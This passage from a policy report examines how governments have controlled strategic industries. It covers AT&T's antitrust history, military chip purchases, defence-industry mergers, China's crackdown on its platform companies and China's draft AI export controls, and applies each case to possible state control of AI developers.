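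By the 1950s AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. Its research subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to any applicant. Some evidence counted against a break-up. According to the website History of Computer Communications, a California regulator had just found that Western Electric's prices were 45 per cent below the independent manufacturers' average.

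*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the Pentagon defended AT&T in the antitrust case. Bell Labs had helped to develop the Allies' radar, and AT&T ran the Sandia laboratory, which worked on nuclear weapons. In 1952 the Pentagon helped AT&T get the case suspended because of the Korean War. The secretary of defence later told the attorney general that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real harm, and AT&T offered to license its patents.

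The consent decree of January 1956 left AT&T intact. The company had to license its existing patents without charge, except to three large companies that already had agreements with it, and its later patents for a reasonable fee. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents, though the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* mentions only the fees. The decree also barred AT&T from any business other than telecommunications. That kept it out of computers, which its managers did not think very important at the time.

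### Where innovation rose and where it did not

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether opening a dominant company's patents helps other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if anyone may use them for free, so citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed from Bell's. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949.

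Until 1954 other companies cited the two groups at about the same rate. From 1955 to 1960 they cited the Bell patents 17 per cent more often than they would have without the decree. The rise began a year before the decree, probably because AT&T had already offered the licences in 1954. Young, small companies and individual inventors cited the Bell patents 32 per cent more, and everyone else about 6 per cent more. Four large companies that already shared patents with Bell showed no increase, so a general boom in Bell's fields probably does not explain the rise.

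Almost all the new citations came from outside the telephone industry, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. The researchers found no increase in citations in telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit. AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a competitor could now use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell its products to. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reported the same contrast in the journal version and found that the increase in other fields lasted.

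Citations measure patents, which are not always useful products, and patent examiners add some of the citations. The working paper's estimate that the extra patents were worth $5.7 billion is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody would have made those inventions without the decree. The contrast between industries is the more useful result for AI. If a government made a developer publish its model weights, companies in other industries could build on them, but a competing developer would gain much less if it still could not get enough chips or reach customers.

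### The break-up

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, this time to separate it from both Western Electric and the local telephone companies. When the trial began in 1981, the Pentagon objected again, warning that a break-up would endanger national security. A task force from several departments urged President Ronald Reagan to drop the case. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, insisted on continuing.

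AT&T expected to lose and settled in January 1982. It gave up its local companies, which were its least profitable part, and kept Western Electric and Bell Labs. In return it could finally enter the computer business. The settlement amended the 1956 decree through the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982). Judge Harold Greene added terms, including a seven-year ban on electronic publishing over AT&T's own lines. The local companies became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. Some later merged, and in 2005 one bought AT&T and took its name.

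The Pentagon had relied on AT&T to plan, run and repair its communications nationwide. Bolling (1983), an army colonel, warned in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* that the armed forces would now have to coordinate many suppliers themselves. He still thought competition might eventually give them a better network.

AT&T's usefulness to the military protected it from the Justice Department for decades. If the armed forces came to rely on an AI developer's models, they might likewise defend the developer against antitrust lawyers or safety regulators. A developer that depended more on the military would therefore not necessarily face stricter control.

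### Apollo, Minuteman and the first chips

Free access to Bell's patents helped an independent chip industry grow. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said the 1949 lawsuit had allowed the industry to "really get started". The government then became its first large customer.

In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, an electronic circuit made from a single piece of semiconductor. He had no government funding, although he knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. *Anteing Up*, a paper for the RAND Corporation (Slomovic, 1988), reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force research programmes each backed a different way to shrink electronics, and that none chose the design that succeeded. Private buyers were sceptical too, and IBM decided not to use integrated circuits in its new computers. In 1962 NASA chose them for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer,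 and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile.

The two programmes paid high prices for early chips, which made it worthwhile for companies to build production lines. Large orders gave manufacturers practice, so they wasted fewer chips and their costs fell. The government also wanted more than one supplier for each part, so companies had to share their know-how. Officials had failed to pick the right design in the laboratory, but they helped the industry greatly by specifying what they needed and buying whatever worked.

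Federal agencies bought all the integrated circuits sold in 1962, 72 per cent in 1965 and 37 per cent in 1968. Their purchases grew from $4 million to $115 million over those years, but civilian sales grew much faster. In 1964 a small company, Scientific Data Systems, shipped the first computer to use the chips, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, and IBM followed in 1969. Across all semiconductors, including transistors, the federal share fell from 48 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1977.

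People often exaggerate the share of chips that went to Apollo and Minuteman. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, say that these two programmes used over 95 per cent of the chips made in 1965. That is hard to reconcile with a share of 72 per cent for all federal buyers. The 95 per cent figure may count chips instead of dollars, but the military usually paid more per chip, so its share of chips should have been lower than its share of spending. A trade magazine, Electronics World (1965), put the military share of sales in 1964 at about 65 per cent, compared with Slomovic's federal figure of 85 per cent. NASA's purchases may explain some of that gap.

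The Pentagon lost influence as its share of the chip market fell. Military chips had to withstand heat and radiation and stay in production for as long as a weapon was in service, and manufacturers preferred to design for the larger civilian market. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to develop advanced chips of its own. The programme had cost nearly $1 billion by 1988. Intel refused to take part. Officials restricted civilian use of the results for fear that the Soviet Union would copy them, which annoyed the companies that had joined. IBM combined the new technology with its own so that the Pentagon could not make it share the result. When Slomovic wrote, only one aircraft was receiving the new chips.

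Cuéllar and colleagues cite the early purchases to support a partnership between government and industry on AI. They acknowledge that private companies are paying for AI, whereas the government paid for Apollo. Another difference is that the first chipmakers sold to the government before they had civilian customers, while AI developers had hundreds of millions of civilian users before the Pentagon became a significant customer. The government can still help by buying AI for uses that the market neglects, but its purchases no longer determine whether the industry gets started.

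### Defence contractors and the dinner of 1993

A chipmaker that disliked the Pentagon's terms could sell to other customers, but a company that builds fighter aircraft can sell only to governments and needs Washington's permission to sell abroad. The Pentagon can therefore influence how the aircraft company keeps its accounts, whom it employs and which companies it merges with.

Many weapons have no market price, so the Pentagon often pays a contractor's costs plus a profit, and government auditors check those costs. Since 1962 the Truth in Negotiations Act has required companies to disclose and certify their costs when they negotiate large contracts without competition. The law exempts ordinary commercial products, so an AI developer that sells the Pentagon much the same service it sells to everyone else can usually avoid this scrutiny, but one that builds a special military model might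 not.

Contractors also need staff with security clearances, which lets the government veto individual employees. Clearance takes an average of 243 days, according to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026). Dubach thinks the first AI developer to build a cleared workforce and secure offices will be hard to replace. More than half of the Pentagon's contract spending goes through open-ended agreements that typically run for five years and can be extended. One of these, for Palantir's Maven targeting software, grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

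In 1993 the Pentagon used its position to reshape the defence industry. Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the main contractors to dinner and told them that the post-Cold War budget could support only about one main supplier for each type of equipment. They said that most of the companies would not survive independently and that the government would not stop them from merging. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the dinner the Last Supper. His company merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Dubach writes that 51 main contractors became five within four years.

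The Pentagon needed no new law and bought no shares, because every company present depended on its budget. But the mergers left it with fewer suppliers, so it depended more on each of them. Officials who encouraged mergers among AI developers could end up in the same position.

Dubach expects AI developers to go the same way, drawn in by classified networks and government-funded computing. His argument is weakest on funding. He says the Pentagon's proposed AI budget for 2026, $13.4 billion, is larger than Anthropic's annual revenue, but he puts that revenue at $14 billion. He also calls the budget a sevenfold increase, but the new figure includes autonomous systems such as drones, while he describes the earlier one, $1.8 billion, as spending on AI alone.

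### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predict that government control over AI developers will grow through a series of separate measures. They reject Aschenbrenner's forecast of a single government project for three reasons. Officials would fear losing the American lead if they ended competition between companies. Buying the developers would be extremely difficult, because they are expensive and companies such as Google and Microsoft have built AI into the rest of their business. The government could also meet most of its security needs with less drastic measures.

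They list thirteen kinds of measure, which they call levers, and order the options within each from mild to severe. Oversight could range from regular reports to officials stationed permanently inside a company, as inspectors are at nuclear power plants. Control over staff could range from security clearances to restrictions on foreign travel to conscription of researchers. A government shareholding could range from a minority stake to a golden share, a majority stake or full ownership.

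Cheng and Katzke expect the government to combine these options to suit each crisis. In one of their scenarios, American intelligence discovers in 2029 that China has built swarms of autonomous drones. The government responds by making developers do more military work, requiring clearances for their key researchers, restricting what they can share abroad, putting its own representatives on their boards and requiring permits for advanced chips. Private shareholders still own the companies, but officials make many of the most important decisions.

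Cheng and Katzke exaggerate their disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who also suggested that developers might stay private and work for the government as Boeing does. The two forecasts differ mainly on speed and on whether the companies would combine. Cheng and Katzke's term "soft nationalization" is also very broad, and if it covers an ordinary contract, their prediction can hardly fail. They accept that it is a poor name for monitoring and oversight alone. The forecast is easier to test if we look at which measures the government has used.

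| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contracts with AI developers | In use, including OpenAI's agreement to work on the Pentagon's classified network |
| Export controls on advanced chips | In use since 2022, with some large sales approved |
| Government access to models before release | In use, but voluntary |
| Reports on large training runs | Required from October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
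| Security clearances | Needed for classified work, not for AI research in general |
| Government shares in a developer | Proposed by President Trump in June 2026 |
| Federal permission to train a large model | Not required |
| Government-appointed directors or managers | Not in use |
| Purchase of a whole developer | Not in use |

The government has mostly used the milder options, as Cheng and Katzke predicted. But control has not grown steadily, because Trump cancelled the reporting requirement that Biden had imposed. Their list of options also omits the harshest step the government has taken against an American developer, the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. They expected officials to draw useful companies closer, but in this case officials tried to drive one away.

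### The case against government-backed monopoly

Each of these measures could also protect the companies the government chooses to work with. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, has warned that treating a few AI companies as national champions would strengthen their dominance and give them an argument against antitrust enforcement. Pai, who favours much less regulation than AI Now does, drew a similar lesson from AT&T, whose promises to the government helped it keep competitors out.

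The 1956 decree supports this objection, because telephone equipment makers did not become more inventive while AT&T controlled the market. The obvious counterexample is Bell Labs, which invented the transistor and the solar cell with money from a protected monopoly. A company facing more competition might not have funded so much basic research. But other companies turned the transistor into an industry, after the government had made AT&T share it. A government that wanted the same benefit from a favoured AI developer would have to make it share its discoveries, which secrecy rules would make very difficult.

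AI has no equivalent of the Bell monopoly yet, since several developers compete for the same customers. The government could create one without meaning to. If only one or two companies had the clearances and secure facilities for military work, they could win most of the contracts even when a competitor had a better model.

### The government's share of sales

A customer's influence over a company depends largely on how much of the company's income it provides. The companies the Pentagon could direct most easily earned a much larger share of their income from government than AI developers do.

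| Seller | Year | Share of sales to government |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of integrated circuits | 1962 | 100% |
| Makers of integrated circuits | 1968 | 37% |
| Makers of all semiconductors | 1977 | 12% |
| Lockheed Martin | 2024 | 92.5% |
| Palantir | 2025 | 53.7% |
| Anthropic (Pentagon contract only) | Early 2026 | 1.4% at most |

The figures for Lockheed Martin and Palantir come from Dubach, who also gives shares of 5 per cent for OpenAI and 2 per cent for Anthropic but cites no source for them. The Anthropic figure assumes that the Pentagon paid the whole $200 million contract in one year, and it leaves out other government customers.

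Anthropic has since grown so much that the contract would matter even less. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the contract would be worth about 0.3 per cent of a year's sales, and the Pentagon's entire $13.4 billion budget for AI and autonomous systems would equal about a fifth.

On this measure, AI developers most resemble the chipmakers of the late 1970s, when Intel could turn the Pentagon down. They could become more like Lockheed if civilian sales collapsed or investors stopped covering their losses, because they would then find government contracts much harder to refuse. Without such a crisis, the Pentagon would have to buy vastly more from them to gain the influence it had over defence contractors at the 1993 dinner.

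AT&T had millions of private customers, but the government still directed much of its business. It regulated AT&T's prices and used an antitrust suit to keep the company out of the computer business. A large civilian income protects an AI developer from threats the government makes as a customer, but not from a new law or an antitrust case.

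## China's campaign against its platform companies, 2020–2026

Alibaba earned nearly all its money from private customers, but this did not protect it when Chinese officials began acting against it in late 2020. Over the next eighteen months, they halted a share sale by its affiliate Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores and banned most for-profit school tutoring. They eased off in 2022, when the economy was weak. William Dalrymple presents the episode as an example to Western governments, while others see it as a preview of how the US government will treat AI developers.

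### Ant and Alibaba

Ant Group ran Alipay, China's largest payment service, and arranged loans for its users. In the autumn of 2020 it was about to raise $37 billion in what would have been the biggest share sale in history. Late that October Jack Ma, the founder of Ant and Alibaba, gave a speech comparing state-run banks to pawnshops and calling financial regulators "an old people's club", according to Aviva Investors (2021). Officials stopped the sale 48 hours before trading was due to begin, and the Shanghai exchange cited changes in financial regulation. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months.

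Many Western reports treated this as revenge for the speech. Angela Zhang, a law professor who has written two books on Chinese regulation, thinks the regulators had a better reason. In an interview, Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024), she explains that Ant called itself a technology company to avoid financial licensing and the rules for lenders. Investors valued it at about $320 billion, roughly four times what they would have paid for a financial company, and the regulators feared a bubble. In her view, the speech mattered because it led them to take their concerns to the country's leaders, who concluded that the whole industry was out of control.

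On 24 December 2020 the antitrust regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, announced that it was investigating Alibaba. Alibaba had been making merchants choose between its shopping sites and its competitors', and ranking the products of those who refused lower in its search results. In February 2021 the regulator issued guidelines against such practices for all platform companies. On 10 April it fined Alibaba 18.23 billion yuan, 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, and told it to submit compliance reports for three years.

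China's Anti-Monopoly Law allows fines of 1 to 10 per cent of a year's sales. *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) points out that the law gives officials little guidance on choosing a figure, and that earlier cases do not bind them. In October 2021, regulators fined the food delivery company Meituan 3 per cent of a year's sales for conduct similar to Alibaba's.

### Didi and the internet regulator

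Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange in June 2021. Within days, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened a cybersecurity review to determine whether Didi's handling of data endangered the country. The Fox Business article *Didi Global's New York Stock Exchange delisting approved by shareholders* reports that Didi had to take down 26 apps and stop registering new users.

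Didi gave up its American listing because of the review, before the regulator had announced any penalty. It told shareholders that it had to complete the review to get its apps restored, and that it could not do so while it was listed in New York (Feng, South China Morning Post). On 23 May 2022, the shareholders voted to delist. They also agreed not to list anywhere else until the delisting was complete, to "better cooperate" with the review (DiDi, 2022). Didi left the exchange on 13 June (TechNode, 2022).

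Five weeks later, the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president one million yuan each. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the company's fine at more than 4 per cent of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 per cent. The regulator's statement, translated in Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine*, lists sixteen violations, including the collection of 107 million pieces of facial recognition data. The regulator also accused Didi of endangering national security but withheld the details on national security grounds. Didi replied that it would "sincerely accept this decision and resolutely obey it".

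Two of the three main laws the regulator cited, on data security and personal information, took effect only after its review of Didi had begun. The regulator argued that Didi had continued to break them. In early 2022 it began to require a similar review of any platform with more than a million users that wanted to list abroad.

### Tutoring, games and investment

Officials went further against tutoring companies than against shopping or taxi companies. In July 2021 they barred companies that taught school subjects from making a profit or raising money on the stock market, in order to reduce pressure on children and costs for parents. Shares in New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, fell by more than 47 per cent, according to Li (2022), a student thesis at NYU Shanghai. In August another agency limited children to one hour of online games a day, only on Fridays, weekends and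 public holidays, and left the companies to enforce it. Officials also stopped approving new games for about nine months, which hurt Tencent and its competitors without a fine or a formal accusation.

The large platforms also gave up some of their power as investors. Tencent cut its stake in the online retailer JD.com from 17 per cent to 2.3 per cent in December 2021, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, closed its strategic investment department a month later.

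### Summonses, Party committees and golden shares

Officials could do much of this without a formal order, by calling in executives and telling them what the government wanted. Asia Business Daily's *Where Next After Alibaba?* lists JD.com, Tencent, Meituan, Pinduoduo and Didi among the companies that officials summoned with Alibaba in late 2020. Three days after they fined Alibaba, officials called in 34 platform companies and gave them a month to correct their behaviour. The companies then published promises to the government. Companies had little to appeal against after these meetings, and Alibaba's punishment gave them a reason to comply.

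Communist Party committees inside companies are a more permanent channel of influence. Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organise at work, and Party rules call for a branch wherever there are three members. A committee in a private company can pass on the Party's wishes and report back, but it has no general legal right to overrule the managers. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2021) notes that the Party has strengthened these committees across Chinese institutions in recent years.

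The state has also bought golden shares, usually about 1 per cent of a company, and generally in the Chinese subsidiary that holds the operating licences rather than in the parent company. In April 2021 a state-backed firm acquired 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. Weibo, a social media company, had sold a similar stake in 2020, and a fund linked to the internet regulator took one in an Alibaba subsidiary in early 2023. Two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but they have good reason to listen to someone who sees the company's plans early and speaks for a government that can withdraw its licences. Outsiders know little about how these appointees have behaved.

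### Easing and renewed enforcement

Zhao's *Regulating big tech in China* reports that an index of Chinese internet companies listed in the United States fell by 52.2 per cent between February 2021 and mid-March 2022. The government then began to reassure investors. By June, with pandemic lockdowns slowing the economy, newspapers were reporting that Ant might revive its share sale. Ant denied it, and KrASIA's *US-listed China stocks tank after Ant IPO revival reports denied* noted that nobody knew whether the regulators had changed their minds. Didi could register new users again from January 2023.

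In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with private entrepreneurs, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two months later the legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which promises private companies fair competition and protection from arbitrary fines. The Cairo Review interprets the law as restating the existing policy that private companies are an important part of the economy. The law also requires companies to follow the Party's leadership, and it gives them no independent court where they can challenge officials who break its promises.

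Antitrust enforcement has since returned. In July 2026 the regulator ordered the travel company Trip.com to pay 5.179 billion yuan for forcing hotels into exclusive agreements and controlling their prices. Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from the hotels in 2025 and took six months to investigate. In September the regulator opened cases against four more booking businesses, including units of Alibaba and Meituan, according to China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026). These cases look more like ordinary antitrust enforcement than the events of 2020 and 2021 did.

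### Why enforcement swings

In *High Wire*, Zhang (2024) explains the campaign through how information and orders move within the Chinese government. Her "dynamic pyramid" model has four main players: the top leaders, the regulators, the companies and the public. Its three features are hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

China's leaders have enormous power but little time or expertise, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. Officials in those agencies depend on the leaders for their careers, so they gain nothing by finding fault with an industry the leaders are promoting. The companies lobby to keep things that way, and censorship mutes public complaints. Bad news reaches the leaders late, after the problem has grown. Once the leaders signal a change, every agency tries to prove its loyalty by being tough, and the courts are too weak to restrain them. Officials do not want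 to report that a favoured campaign has gone wrong, so the leaders learn about the damage late too. They then reverse course abruptly, and the cycle starts again. In her 2021 paper, Zhang compares this to a controller that can only switch a machine fully on or fully off.

She sees the same pattern in China's pandemic policy, in which harsh lockdowns ended almost overnight. Her account also explains why an industry the government had sheltered from foreign competitors for years could lose the government's favour within weeks.

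The model is less useful for forecasting because it does not specify what will set off a crackdown or when. In 2024 Zhang made one testable prediction, that China would regulate AI laxly until something really bad happened. Beijing has since drafted tight controls on AI exports. China had not had an AI disaster, though an American model had alarmed Beijing. It also consulted companies beforehand and gave the public a month to comment. If future rules are made this way, regulation may swing less sharply than her model implies.

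### Measuring the damage

Zhang says that Alibaba lost more than 75 per cent of its market value during the crackdown. That loss also reflects the pandemic, a slowing economy and stronger competitors. To isolate the effect of the antitrust case, Khoo and colleagues used an event study, which compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market.

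Researchers found that Alibaba's shares fell by between 8.6 and 18.2 per cent more than expected in Hong Kong when the regulator announced its investigation. The shares rose by up to 7.3 per cent when it announced the record fine, evidently because investors had feared something worse. Over the whole investigation, they lost between 17 and 25 per cent relative to the market. The researchers also built a "synthetic Alibaba" from similar companies, which suggested that the case had cost Alibaba 7 to 9 per cent in gross profit margin. The fine equalled 4.2 per cent of the value lost around the two announcements, compared with 13 per cent in American cases and 16 per cent in European ones.

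The results for the days around each announcement are the most trustworthy, since neither the pandemic nor the property market changed much over those days. Over four months, other government actions against Ant and the platforms could account for part of the loss. *Analysing the Impact of China's Crackdown on Stock Market Performance*, a firm-level study of six Chinese companies, includes interest and housing rates in its calculation. But it uses a single variable for the entire crackdown, which would also reflect anything else that changed during those months.

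*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Ke Rong, Daniel Sokol, Di Zhou and Feng Zhu, compares venture investment in 41 industries where six large platforms were strong with investment in 127 where they were not, for a year before and a year after the February 2021 guidelines. It reports that monthly investments in the first group fell by 22.66 per cent relative to the second, and the number of new companies by 17.37 per cent. Early-stage funding fell most. These findings contradict the usual hope that restraining large companies makes room for small ones.

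Comparing industries month by month removes the effect of shocks that hit them all equally, but not of shocks that hit the platforms' industries harder. Those 41 industries include tourism, ride-hailing and property services, which the pandemic and the property slump were bound to affect. The researchers repeated the analysis 500 times on randomly chosen industries and found no effect, but this does not rule out the problem, because random industries would not be concentrated in the sectors those shocks hit hardest.

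An earlier version of the study, Rong, Sokol and colleagues' *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), includes two more checks. The fall in investment was larger when the comparison covered only the six months on either side of the guidelines, before the worst of the property slump. Leaving out education hardly changed the fall in investment but reduced the fall in new companies from about 19 per cent to 15 per cent, so the tutoring ban explains some of the fall in new companies.

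The raw averages in the same version make the result look less dramatic. Monthly investments per industry fell from 3.43 to 3.08 in industries where the platforms were strong, and rose from 3.84 to 5.18 elsewhere. Most of the gap came from growth in the other industries. This fits the claim in *High Wire* that the crackdown pushed investors from consumer businesses towards technologies the government considered strategic, but it is weaker evidence that the campaign destroyed investment overall.

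The data also end in January 2022, so they cannot explain the later slump. Venture capital and private equity investment in China fell by 38.7 per cent in the first half of 2024, two years after the easing, according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*. Lasting fear of the government may be one cause, alongside the weak economy. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, nevertheless cites the study as proof that European-style rules for platforms stifle innovation. But the study examined sudden rules with immediate punishments, which may frighten investors more than rules that companies expect.

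### How China regulates its AI developers

The regulators of China's platform companies now also supervise AI. The internet regulator's main concern is the content that models produce for the public. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) finds that controlling information was the central goal of three sets of rules, which cover recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic content (2022) and generative AI (2023).

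A developer must assess the safety of any chatbot that could influence public opinion, and register it, before offering it to the Chinese public. The developer tests how the model answers sensitive questions and submits the results, along with information about its training data, to the internet regulator's local office. The office can ask for changes before the regulator accepts the registration. In practice, registration works much like a licence to offer a public service, although companies can do research without it. The legislature included a broader AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared.

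Controls on founders and researchers are less formal. In early 2025 American newspapers reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. No published rule sets out these restrictions, so it is hard to know how many people they affect.

The Chinese government intervened after the AI company Manus tried to leave the country. Manus released a popular AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, in the spring of 2025, and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to a Chinese magazine article by Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. In April 2026 the government prohibited the purchase and told the parties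 to undo it. New rules on investment abroad took effect in July. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again.

### The October 2026 draft

That July, officials also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China, a research firm, said the government was trying to balance security against keeping Chinese models competitive. In August, the internet regulator published a plan to help Chinese digital companies expand abroad.

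On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft bans the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data and of some agents built for defence or government, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other technologies would need a licence. Rong Zhihui reports that a large model would fall into this group if it met any one of these conditions:

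- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The controls cover transfers of the technology, including the installation of a restricted model on computers abroad. They do not stop foreigners from using a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft would therefore exempt the published version of Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is just as large but which Baidu has kept closed.

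Exporters had to register some transfers immediately, and the public could comment until 15 November. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the government calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. The revision came two months after the Manus sale collapsed, which suggests that officials also wanted a general rule to replace a one-off intervention.

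### Steering or nationalization

The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay argues that "state steering" describes this system better than nationalization. Chinese officials can direct AI developers through registration, data rules, government purchases, access to state-funded computing and partnerships with state companies, so they have little need to seize a company. Seizure might also drive away the researchers and commercial customers who make it valuable. The essay predicts that Beijing will build a "strategic exoskeleton" around its developers and leave them privately owned.

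It also rejects as incomplete the American view that China's AI companies are already "nationalized in all but name". It argues that the companies compete fiercely, choose their own research and have not been deeply involved in military work. The last point is open to dispute, since a senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military.

The essay is less clear about where steering ends. It says Beijing can make a private developer "function like a national asset", and that both countries are closer to "functional nationalization" than to seizure. Whether this differs from nationalization in all but name depends on which decisions officials make. They decide what a chatbot may say to the Chinese public and whether a foreigner may buy its maker. As far as outsiders can tell, they do not decide which model DeepSeek trains next or how. This is soft nationalization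 of some important decisions, with others left to the company.

### Whether Beijing can command its developers at will

Nearly everything the government achieved in this campaign involved stopping companies from doing something. It halted Ant's share sale, new user registrations at Didi, profits from tutoring and Meta's purchase of Manus. No court delayed the government for long, and the companies thanked it for correcting them. On that evidence, it could very probably stop an AI developer from releasing a model or selling itself to a foreign buyer.

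Making a company invent something is much harder. Zhang told Hendrix that the government may have wanted the platforms to turn to advanced technology, but that the crackdown had weakened them and probably widened their gap with American competitors. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that the campaign had not targeted. Officials can offer developers money and computing capacity, but they cannot force a company to make a breakthrough, and a frightened company may take fewer risks.

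Officials also depend on the companies for advice. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced China's AI rules to debates that started from the leaders' concerns and involved mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies. The July 2026 talks may be another example. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the best models, but the October draft left access through apps and programming interfaces open, as companies selling abroad would have wanted. The talks alone do not prove that the companies changed officials' minds.

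The government also did not see everything in time. Manus moved its staff to Singapore months before the ministries acted, and they took another four months to prohibit the sale. "At will" therefore overstates Beijing's power. It can veto almost anything it notices, but its ability to direct research is much less certain.

### Whether Washington is copying Beijing

Zhang told Hendrix that American policy towards Chinese companies has the same hierarchy and volatility. She gave the example of TikTok, which Trump tried to ban as president and then defended as a candidate. She blames the wide discretion that presidents have over national security, where judges rarely intervene. American AI developers now face some of this too, as officials have pressed them for early access to their models and Trump has proposed taking shares in them.

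But the simpler explanation for this likeness is that both governments think AI matters for security and have chosen similar tools. The likeness is not evidence that Washington copied Beijing, and some borrowing went from Washington to Beijing. China's draft threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Biden's 2023 reporting rule, and its commerce ministry says it followed international practice. Washington also restricted chip exports four years before Beijing proposed to restrict models. American officials had plenty of precedents at home, too. Burleson ran the telephones with informal advice from AT&T's president, and Aspin used a dinner with defence executives to reshape their industry.

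Chinese and American companies differ greatly in their ability to resist those tools. *Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value*, by Huang, Yin and colleagues, compared antitrust cases against Chinese and American platforms between 2010 and 2022. When Chinese officials opened an investigation, the company's shares fell sharply. When American or European officials opened one, the shares barely moved, and they fell only when a penalty was imposed. The paper attributes this to slower procedures and less certain outcomes in the West, where a company can fight a case for years. Investors in an American AI developer would therefore have less reason to worry when an ordinary case opens. Those procedures protect a company less when the government claims national security.

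Elections affect how early a government hears complaints more than whether it changes a policy. China reversed its campaign without an election because the economy was suffering, while in the United States a newly elected president ended Biden's reporting rule within a day of taking office. China's tutoring companies could not fund an opposition party, and their customers could not vote for one. American AI developers and their critics can do both, long before a problem reaches the president. The same freedom lets rich companies delay rules that the public wants, a danger Zhang also finds in China's years of lax enforcement.

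The firms' dependence on state approval probably matters most. A Chinese platform needs permission to publish a game, offer loans, list abroad or launch a public chatbot, and officials can withhold any of these permissions to press the company on an unrelated matter. Didi delisted from New York to get its apps restored, and the size of its fine mattered little by comparison. An American AI developer can release a model without a federal licence, so officials who want to influence it have fewer approvals to withhold. If Congress introduced such a licence to make models safer, later administrations could also withhold it from companies that displeased them.

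## Governments as part-owners of strategic companies, 1914–2026

Chinese officials use golden shares of about 1 per cent to get board seats at platform companies. In 1914 the British government bought a much larger stake, just over half of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. It kept a large holding for more than seventy years and seldom told the company what to do. In modern times the United States mostly bought into companies to rescue them, until the summer of 2025, when it began taking stakes in companies it considers strategic. Politicians on the right and the left now want it to take stakes in AI developers too.

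### Anglo-Persian Oil

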